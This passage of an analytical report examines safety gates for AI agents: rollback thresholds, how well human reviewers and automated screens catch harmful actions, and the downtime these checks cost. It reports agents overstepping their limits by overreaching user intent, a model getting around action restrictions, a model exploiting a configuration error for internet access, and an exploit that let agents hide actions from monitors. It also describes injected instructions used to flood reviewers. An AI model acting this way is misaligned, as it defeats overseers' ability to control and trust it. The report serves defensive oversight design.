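The 11.1% figure again shows the problem with loose budgets. Zhang and colleagues also tested budgets of 20% and 30%, which an app with no gate would have met under changing conditions. The low measured error rates are therefore better evidence for the gate than the guarantee is. In a separate set of runs under changing conditions with the 30% budget, 7.7% of the actions the gate approved were unsafe.

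The tradeoff was a large number of false alarms. In those runs, the gate approved only 47% of the safe actions, and the app achieved 40% of the energy savings that perfect foresight would have allowed. In a test on real radio equipment, the operator required a data rate of at least 30 megabits per second, and the gate refused to weaken the signal by 35 or 40 decibels. When the researchers bypassed the gate, the 40-decibel step pushed the rate below the limit, but the 35-decibel step kept it just above, so that refusal was a false alarm. A network operator may accept wasting a few kilowatt-hours to avoid dropped calls, but a company whose agent earns money with each action might choose differently.

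### Thresholds on live measures

After an action or a new version of an agent goes live, the gate can compare real measurements with the threshold. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a new version at first. If a quality measure crosses its threshold, an alarm triggers an automatic rollback to an earlier version, which should take less than five minutes.

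A small trial limits the damage, but it also limits the evidence. With 5% of the booking service's traffic, a new agent takes 500 actions a day. If 10% of its look-ups fail instead of 1%, the difference shows within a few hundred look-ups. A rise in harmful actions from 0.1% to 0.2% takes longer to detect. In a week, the company should expect seven harmful actions instead of 3.5, but an agent still at 0.1% would produce seven or more in about one week out of 15. After three weeks, 21 harmful actions instead of 10.5 would be hard to explain by chance.

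The 95% of customers still using the old agent provide a live baseline. Comparing the two groups over the same hours avoids mistaking a slow day for a fault in the new agent. The comparison fails if one group affects the other. For example, if the new agent overbooks rooms, the old agent's customers can't get them either, so both groups do worse and the difference between them looks small.

The observation window, the time the gate monitors a change, has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. The problem with the partner travel site appeared after an hour, but a customer may dispute a card payment weeks later. A longer window also requires keeping old snapshots longer. The company could monitor look-ups for a day before expanding a trial and still check payment disputes for two months.

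Gradual harm can stay below the threshold indefinitely if the baseline moves with it. In the robot experiment described at the start, the software restored an old skill when performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. A skill that lost 5% of its performance every round would always be less than 10% below that median, so it would never trigger a rollback, even after losing almost two-thirds of its original performance over 20 rounds. AWS advises comparing with a version that the team has explicitly marked as good, which may be older than the previous version. A running score like OpenTwin's also helps, because small deviations add up. Its detector took about 69 readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and between two and three readings for a shift of three standard deviations.

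More data doesn't help if the measure overstates performance, as it might when a language model grades the agent's work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated 3,000 series of ten proposed updates for each combination of sample size and evaluator bias. When the evaluator slightly overrated updates, a simple rule for accepting them let no harmful ones through. At the highest bias, the same rule accepted harmful updates in 2,997 of the 3,000 series, and raising the sample size from 5,000 to 80,000 made no difference. A stricter rule accepted no harmful updates, but with the smallest samples it had only 53% to 76% power to accept good ones, compared with 100% for the simple rule. The booking company could check for this bias by having a person grade a random sample of the same work.

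The threshold for putting the agent back in charge should be stricter than the one for removing it. Suppose the gate removes the agent when fewer than 98% of the last 1,000 look-ups succeed. Chance alone moves that figure by about 0.4 points, so letting the agent return at 98% could cause the rapid switching seen in unlatched designs. Requiring 99% for half an hour would prevent most of it, but good results under the fixed rules show only that those rules work. To get evidence about the agent, the company could repair the fault and then give the agent 5% of the traffic again.

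## Whether reviewers catch the actions they should refuse

The case for human approval assumed a reviewer who catches 70% of harmful actions. Supporters argue that the reviewer has information the gate lacks, including what she wants. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people supervise a web-browsing agent and found that the participants' idea of a correct result often changed during the task. One participant noticed an error and decided the result was acceptable anyway. Critics answer that the reviewer's knowledge doesn't help if she has stopped reading the requests, which they expect to happen after a few hundred harmless ones.

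### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

Reviewers may well approve requests without reading them, but the approval rate can't show this, because most requests may deserve approval. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, like the booking agent's actions, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. Users who approved 97% would be refusing at least 29 harmless requests in every 1,000.

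Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. But people can reject a plan simply because they would rather do the job another way.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they find them tiresome. In June 2026, about 43% of active command-line users had a standing rule that let an interpreter such as Python run without a prompt, which permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

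Users who approve actions automatically may still be watching the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often.

To measure reviewers' carelessness, researchers need requests with a known right answer. They can plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many the reviewer refuses. They also have to count the harmless requests the reviewer refuses, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every harmful one.

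### Studies with planted mistakes

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it measured.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but the agent builds the report from raw invoice rows. Its request to send the file looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made it. Some volunteers saw an ordinary prompt, while others also saw the user's original instruction, the file's history and a sentence describing what the action would do.

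In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had requested.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 programmers working with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent wrote faulty code that passed the supplied checks, and the programmers had to find and fix the fault themselves.

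| Study | What people had to catch | How common it was | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden fault in code | One task in three | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | A forbidden action | Half of requests | 45% |
| Yan, every action needs approval | An action outside the task | 7 of 18 requests | 60% |
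| Hossain and colleagues, consequence shown | A forbidden action | Half of requests | 76% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people did worst where harm was rare and they had no reason to expect it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, of 303 people who used agents an attacker had secretly compromised, only 8.6% noticed the deception. Real approval work probably resembles these two studies more than the ones where a third or more of the requests were bad.

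Anthropic's testers risked nothing of their own, because they worked in an environment built for the study. An engineer protecting her company's database might read commands more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the automatic alternative to human review. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

### Automation bias and fading attention

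Older research on automation offers two explanations for these misses. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. The other, from research on vigilance and complacency, is that people monitor a system less closely the longer it works without a fault.

The newer studies fit both explanations, but the evidence that reviewers get worse during a session is weaker. In Anthropic's test, the catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop could come from testers who click quickly and so get through more prompts. The testers also missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses.

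Dissanayake and colleagues found that when the task right after an agent's visible failure contained a hidden fault, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct agent code came in between, they fixed the fault in only one of 11 cases. This suggests that alertness fades quickly, though the 11 cases came from six people. Overall, programmers caught about 39% of hidden faults before seeing a visible failure and 40% after.

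The same study gives clearer evidence of misplaced trust. In 79% of the cases where programmers missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. So a company can't identify careless approvals by asking reviewers how confident they were.

### Asking less often

Sending reviewers fewer, better-chosen requests is meant to reduce approval fatigue, but it didn't raise the share of bad actions they blocked in Yan's experiment. One group reviewed only ten of the 18 actions because a language model had already approved the other eight, all harmless. Reviewers should have refused seven of the ten. They blocked 54% of the bad actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed all 18. The session required only about two minutes of decisions, so the experiment couldn't test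 whether fewer requests help over a working day, but it does show that people can approve bad actions without being tired.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. This group blocked only about 40% of the bad actions, and participants had approved 133 of the 148 that ran. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, everyone in the group who was asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome.

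In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when to interrupt a long task by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work if an error is found late. In a study with 48 participants, these intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% preferred them. The study measured time saved on ordinary errors, so it doesn't show that the checks would lead people to refuse harmful actions more often.

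### Letting software screen the requests

Automatic screening goes further by having a model judge each request and involving a person only in doubtful cases. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check reconsiders what the filter flagged. The fast filter alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions. The slower check reduces that to 0.4%, but raises the share of real overreaching actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

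OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The table shows the two developers' published error rates.

| Software | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | 10,000 real actions by employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| | 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
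| | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Real requests that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
| | Artificial cases of overreach | Missed 9.7% |
| | Artificial attacks through planted instructions | Missed 0.7% |

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. Adding the testers as a second check would have helped very little, because they refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

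Reviewers can do much worse when instructions are vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and stopped 19.8% of the harmless ones. The test covered tasks such as cleaning up branches and restarting services, with prompts that varied in how specific they were. Many actions never reached the model that judges requests, but even among those that did, the model missed 70.3% of the ones it should have blocked. Another language model labelled the actions, with some human verification, so the exact figures deserve caution.

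Anthropic found that when its classifier misses a dangerous action, it has usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the project's history. The user can settle this kind of question in seconds because she knows what she meant. This is a good argument for combining the classifier with human approval, provided that the classifier can flag uncertain cases for the user.

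Adding a human reviewer can also let through harmful actions that the software flagged. Suppose a screen with auto mode's error rates checks the booking agent's 10,000 daily actions. It would flag about 8.3 of the ten harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. Refusing every flagged action would stop the 8.3 harmful ones. A reviewer who makes the final decision and catches 60% of harmful actions would stop only about five, but would allow most of the 40 harmless ones.

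Both developers therefore send a refusal back to the agent first, so it can look for a safer method. In an example that Trębacz and colleagues give from OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the software refused seven of them. The agent found another way in four cases, and the other three reached the user. In auto mode, Anthropic also blocks some actions that the user cannot approve, such as sending secrets outside the company.

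A screening model's errors depend partly on what it reads. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that giving language-model overseers a detailed record of another model's work cut misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. By the paper's calculation, this tradeoff is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

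Neither company presents screening as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Showing plans and effects

Reviewing a whole plan interrupts people less often, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that they engage with plans. But *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using agents for tasks such as booking flights, found that plausible plans easily led users to misjudge how far to trust the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks people to approve its plan and then its finished code. The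 second check can catch a departure from the plan, but it comes too late to prevent any irreversible actions the agent took along the way.

Another weakness is that an approval prompt may not show what an action will do. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Showing the action's effect, as in the request to delete the duplicate reservations, addresses this weakness.

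The best evidence on whether reviewers catch unsafe actions comes from Hossain and colleagues. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with an ordinary prompt to 24.2% when volunteers saw the full history and the consequence. Most of the improvement came from the extra information. With a plain log of the same facts in time order, the figure was 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the fuller display could be due to chance. The fuller display also took 33 seconds to review instead of 16, and volunteers refused 14% of harmless requests instead of 8%.

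A better display can also increase misplaced confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the answers they wrongly accepted. Reviewers would also get no description of the harm when the monitor behind the display misses a violation. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test.

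### Practice with known bad cases

Showing reviewers their own mistakes may help. After Dissanayake and colleagues told programmers how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden faults the programmers fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice with the interface could explain some of that gain. Li and colleagues report that over 90% of participants who recognised the risk said the experience had made them more cautious, but this self-report doesn't measure how many risks they would catch.

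A company can test its own reviewers by planting requests they should refuse, set up so that approving one has no effect. Thirty would be enough to distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one, since a reviewer who catches 70% of harmful requests should refuse about 21 and one who catches 10% should refuse about three. The planted requests should be as hard to recognise as real mistakes, or the test will make reviewers look better than they are.

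### When the catch rate falls to 0.1

The company can then put the measured catch rate into the escalation rule, which compares the average loss a review prevents with the $20 cost of asking. For an action with a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million, a fall in the catch rate from 0.7 to 0.1 cuts the average saving from $700 to $100, so asking is still worthwhile. If the possible loss is $100,000, the saving falls from $70 to $10, which is less than the cost of asking. At the same one-in-1,000 chance, the break-even loss rises from about $28,600 to $200,000. Even for the $1 million action, a review with a catch rate of 0.1 leaves $900 of the $1,000 expected loss, so the company also needs some other protection.

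## What these designs cost in uptime

A rollback-and-alert design reduces an agent's working time in four ways. The simulation delays every action, and false alarms stop the agent needlessly. Customers get poorer service while the backup policy is running. When the checking system breaks down, an agent that needs its approval can't act.

### A day of checks and alarms

Suppose the booking agent takes one action at a time and each simulation lasts two seconds. At 10,000 actions a day, the simulations add about 5.6 hours. The company may not notice if the agent has time to spare. If each action takes three seconds to carry out, for example, simulation lengthens the day's work from 8.3 hours to 13.9, which still fits into a day. But a customer whose date change needs five actions waits an extra ten seconds.

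The checks also use computing capacity. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. On a fixed set of machines, a 20% overhead leaves 83% of the capacity for the agents, and a 100% overhead leaves half.

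Alarms can take far more time than simulations. The strict gate from the section on thresholds raises 209 alarms a day, and the looser one raises 28. Suppose the agent stops at every alarm, a reviewer is always free, and each review takes five minutes.

| | Strict gate | Looser gate |
|---|---|---|
| Time stopped | 17.4 hours (73% of the day) | 2.3 hours (10%) |
| Value lost if nothing replaces the agent | 73% | 10% |
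| Value lost if a backup policy delivers 60% of normal value | 29% | 4% |

Only 9.5 of the strict gate's alarms are real, so false alarms account for 16.7 of its 17.4 hours of stoppage. It stops 1.5 more harmful actions a day than the looser gate and adds about ten hours of stoppage for each one.

The table assumes the agent still proposes all 10,000 actions. With the strict gate, reviews and simulations would leave the agent only about an hour a day to carry out those actions. An agent that needs three seconds per action would finish about 7,700 a day, and the rest would pile up.

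Downtime depends on the length of each review as much as on the number of alarms. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed 33 seconds with the fuller display. If each review took that long, the strict gate's 209 daily reviews would stop the agent for only 8% of the day. But the engineer in the booking example needed twenty minutes to read through the affected rows, and 209 reviews of that length would take almost 70 hours.

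A backup policy reduces the loss to customers but doesn't improve the agent's uptime. The 60% is also an average. The booking service's fixed rules serve a customer who wants a new room as well as the agent would, but they don't help one whose flight has moved. The rules may also stay in force long after the review, until an engineer reinstates the agent.

### Why waits grow so sharply

Requests queue when several agents share a reviewer, or when one agent handles many bookings in parallel and keeps sending requests while earlier ones wait. An agent that does one thing at a time can't create a queue by itself, because it stops at its first request.

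In the simplest standard model of a queue, requests arrive at random and a single reviewer takes varying amounts of time over them. The average wait before a review starts is

*W* = *S* × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where *S* is the average length of a review and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. For five-minute reviews:

| Reviewer's time in use | Average wait before the review starts |
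|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 73% | 13 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

The waits grow because the reviewer can clear a backlog only when she isn't handling new requests. Suppose ten requests arrive together and need 50 minutes of work. If new requests normally take up half her time, she needs 100 minutes to catch up. If they take up 90% of it, she needs more than eight hours, and another cluster will probably arrive before she finishes.

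If the agent can work on other bookings during a review, the strict gate delays about 2% of actions instead of stopping all work for 73% of the day. With a reviewer on duty around the clock, the delay averages 18 minutes, made up of a 13-minute wait and a five-minute review. Two or three bookings are frozen at any moment.

However, the reviews still take 17.4 hours of work. One reviewer on an eight-hour shift gets through 96 of the 209 requests and leaves 113 for the next day, when another 209 arrive. The queue never stops growing, so the formula does not apply.

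Agents can lose time overnight even without a gate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An agent that gets stuck at 8 p.m. and gets no help until 9 a.m. loses 13 hours, much more than it would lose to the looser gate in a day.

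If two reviewers are each busy 90% of the time, sharing one queue of requests cuts the average wait from 45 minutes to about 21, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Bigger teams gain more, but only if the requests have separate causes, because a single event that makes every agent ask for help at once leaves all the reviewers with a backlog.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

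On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits at the intersection until somebody answers.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. According to Waymo's January filing to California's utilities regulator (2026), some signals had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the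 next day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The total overstates the effect of the queue because it includes stops in ordinary congestion or behind erratic drivers.

Outsiders can't calculate how overloaded the remote workers were. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey's questions disclosed how often remote assistants step in. In an article on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) reported that in February it had about 70 people on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. If each answer took one minute, a worker would be fully occupied if each of those 43 cars asked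 for help once every 43 minutes. A car in ordinary traffic might ask much less often, but one meeting a series of dark traffic signals could easily ask more often.

The backlog also spread to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which people needed for clearing the streets. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in at least one case emergency workers waited on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo attributed the hotline delays to the surge in requests as well at a later hearing.

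Robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Releasing one car may achieve nothing until the car in front has moved, so a reviewer who answers requests in order of arrival can answer many of them without clearing the street. The queue formula leaves this out because it treats each request as separate.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. Waymo's account largely fits this. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment and hadn't yet adapted them to its current scale. It also told the regulator that its cars can confidently recognise a dead signal in most situations. Many of the requests were therefore probably false alarms, meaning the car could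 have crossed safely without asking.

### When the checking system fails

A power cut affects the agents, but the checks can also break down by themselves. Suppose the booking agent can act only if the gate, the database-branching service and the simulator are all working, and that they are available 99.9%, 99.5% and 99% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are up for

0.999 × 0.995 × 0.99 = 98.4%

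of the time. The agent loses about 5.8 days a year, although no single component is down for more than 3.7. If all three depend on the same data centre and tend to fail together, the total could be as low as 3.7 days. A second simulator with the same reliability would cut the loss to about 2.2 days, provided that it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

Safeguards can also contribute to an outage while working as intended. OpenAI reported on its status page that requests to several models failed or slowed down for about 30 minutes. The cause was an interaction between automated systems that allocate computing capacity. A protective circuit breaker had earlier paused some of their scheduling.

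The company has to decide in advance what happens when the simulator is down. A gate fails closed if it then blocks the agent's actions, and fails open if it lets them run unchecked. The looser gate normally stops eight harmful actions a day, so each day of failing open lets eight more through. Repairing the damage costs $400 at $50 per action, or $19,200 at $2,400 per action. Failing closed costs 40% of the value of a day's work, assuming the backup policy delivers the other 60%. The company should therefore fail open if a day of the agent's work is worth more than $1,000 at the lower repair cost, or $48,000 at the higher one.

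A design can also block only some types of action during an outage. Blocking only the 200 daily deletions keeps 98% of the agent's work going and stops four of the ten harmful actions.

*Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which agents keep managing a mobile network when the digital twin that helps them plan becomes unreliable. A gate allows a change only if it passes several tests, including limits on the predicted risk, the uncertainty, the number of cells affected and the number of recent changes. If the twin fails, or its predictions drift too far from live measurements, the agent works from live measurements alone and makes smaller changes. The gate also tightens its limits until the twin is reliable again.

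He and colleagues tested a version without the twin in a simulated network of 12 cells and 20 users. Performance fell moderately on average, but sharply in rare conditions such as a sudden crowd. The average may therefore understate the risk of continuing without the twin, since the twin is most likely to drift when traffic changes quickly, which is also when the agent needs it most. The test left the twin out altogether, so it doesn't show how well the agent copes with losing it halfway through a task. Continuing without the gate is much riskier than continuing without the twin. When the researchers removed the gate's checks and kept the twin, energy use, control messages and the number of actions rose more than with any other change they tried, because large changes had side effects that later ones had to correct.

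Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, describes a data-centre controller that validates every configuration change against a digital twin before applying it. If a controller followed this rule without exception, it could not change the configuration while the twin was unavailable. Jobs would keep running where they were, but Cruzes notes that the power grid's carbon intensity can change within an hour, so an arrangement that met a strict carbon limit at noon might break it by one o'clock.

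If the agent stops for long, people have to do its work by hand. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends keeping emergency instructions somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent's own infrastructure, with offline copies. It also recommends a clear trigger for switching to manual work, such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, so that staff don't lose time debating whether to start. It advises staff to talk through the steps every quarter and practice them in a full drill twice a year.

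All of this assumes that somebody notices the failure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A monitor that misses actions this way fails open even though nobody chose that behaviour, and an ordinary availability figure would still count it as working. Operators can detect the problem by sending a known bad action through the system every few minutes, set up to have no real effect if it passes, and checking that an alarm follows.

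### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The longest stoppages may come from stopping everything to repair the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built to work by itself for very long periods, after the model got around restrictions on its actions. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity.

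The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI calls the first version "deliberately conservative" and has since tuned it to interrupt less. The post describes how OpenAI brought the agent back, but it doesn't say how long the pause lasted or how many sessions the monitor stopped wrongly, so the lost uptime is unknown.

The pauses after the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are easier to measure. OpenAI stopped work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored restricted code execution, then examined the workloads one by one. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. In September, a research model used a configuration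 error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after that pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

Any training affected by both pauses lost 25 days, about 7% of a year and more than four times the 5.8 days lost to component failures in the booking example. A company that plans only for false alarms and short outages could therefore overlook its largest source of downtime. The September pause was partly useful, because OpenAI had agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training.

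OpenAI now also has a rule for single alerts. When its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule seems to let the activity continue while people investigate, whereas Waymo's cars wait for an answer before they move. Under this rule, false alarms would never stop the booking service's agent if each review took five minutes. But if nobody resolved an alert, the agent could take about 208 more actions before the pause, which is acceptable only if the company can reverse them.

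### Alarms that somebody triggers on purpose

Anyone who can trigger alarms can use a gate to stop the agent. Suppose an attacker sends messages to the booking service, each with a hidden instruction to delete every reservation. The agent follows each instruction and proposes the deletion, and the gate correctly refuses. No reservation is lost, but if each refusal stops the agent for a five-minute review, 288 messages spread evenly over a day keep it stopped all day.

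If the agent handles requests in parallel, an attacker can overload the reviewer instead. Even working around the clock, she can handle at most 288 requests a day. The strict gate already sends her 209, so 79 more would fill her time, and a script can send that many in seconds. The looser gate leaves room for 260 more. Its lower number of false alarms therefore makes the service harder to overload, a benefit the earlier comparison left out.

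The attacker may also use the flood to hide a harmful request, which is more likely to get through if the reviewer is hurrying to clear 100 similar ones. If the gate approves requests automatically when the queue is too long, the attacker can use the flood to bypass review, and if it blocks them, the flood halts the agent's work. A company that can't prevent both should choose according to the stakes, letting an overdue deletion expire but an overdue date change go ahead.

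The gate can limit the damage by grouping alarms by source. After three alarms from one customer, it could automatically refuse that customer's requests and let the agent keep handling everyone else's. An attacker with many accounts can avoid this, and an honest customer with an unusual request may be blocked temporarily. The company can also reserve one reviewer for high-stakes actions, so that a large number of ordinary alarms doesn't delay them.

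The December 2025 power cut had the same effect on Waymo as an attack would have had, and anyone who could confuse many cars at once might be able to repeat it.

### Getting some of the time back

Checking only risky actions saves the most time. If the gate simulates only the 200 daily deletions, the simulations take less than seven minutes instead of 5.6 hours. On the strict setting, the gate raises about eight alarms, which stop the agent for 2.7% of the day. But it stops fewer than four of the ten harmful actions, because the other six aren't deletions. Checking everything, with the strict setting for deletions and the looser one for the rest, raises about 32 alarms and stops between eight and nine harmful actions. The reviews take 11% of the day, barely more than with the looser setting throughout. Varying the threshold for different actions looks like a better way to save review time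 than leaving some unchecked, though the simulations still take 5.6 hours.

Simulating ahead can recover most of those hours. While the agent carries out one action, the gate predicts the next and tests it. If the prediction is right 80% of the time and each action takes at least two seconds, the delay falls from 5.6 hours to 1.1. Planarian similarly uses waiting time to save its statepoints. But the simulation has to start from a state that doesn't exist yet, so if the current action has an unexpected result, or a customer changes the booking in the meantime, the gate must discard the forecast and run it again. The twin built by He and colleagues instead uses spare time to simulate rare events, such as the loss of several cells, and prepare tested responses for the agents to use when there is no time to simulate.

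Batching saves the reviewer's time but not the agent's. Suppose she can review ten similar requests together in eight minutes, when reviewing them separately would take 50. The strict gate's alarms then take 2.8 hours of her day instead of 17.4. But with an alarm about every seven minutes, a batch of ten takes roughly an hour to fill, and the first request waits that long. An agent that works on one thing at a time can't use batches, because it stops at its first request and doesn't produce a second until the first is reviewed.

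One decision can also replace many separate ones. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and its director of product management says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. Waymo has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in assistance requests, so that staff can react before the queue gets long. Marking the region probably suits a power cut better than adding reviewers, since every car's request concerns the same fact. However, a wrong decision about a region affects every car in it rather than one car at one intersection.

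Letting unaffected work continue turned the 73% stoppage into an 18-minute delay for a few bookings. On a larger scale, OpenAI says its summer pause did not halt all research, because some workloads resumed while others waited, and it moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. A company using this approach must know which work is unaffected. A deletion awaiting approval needs to delay only the reservations it would change, so the agent can keep serving everyone else. But a change of payment provider affects every booking that involves money, so the agent may have little to do except look things up while that request waits.
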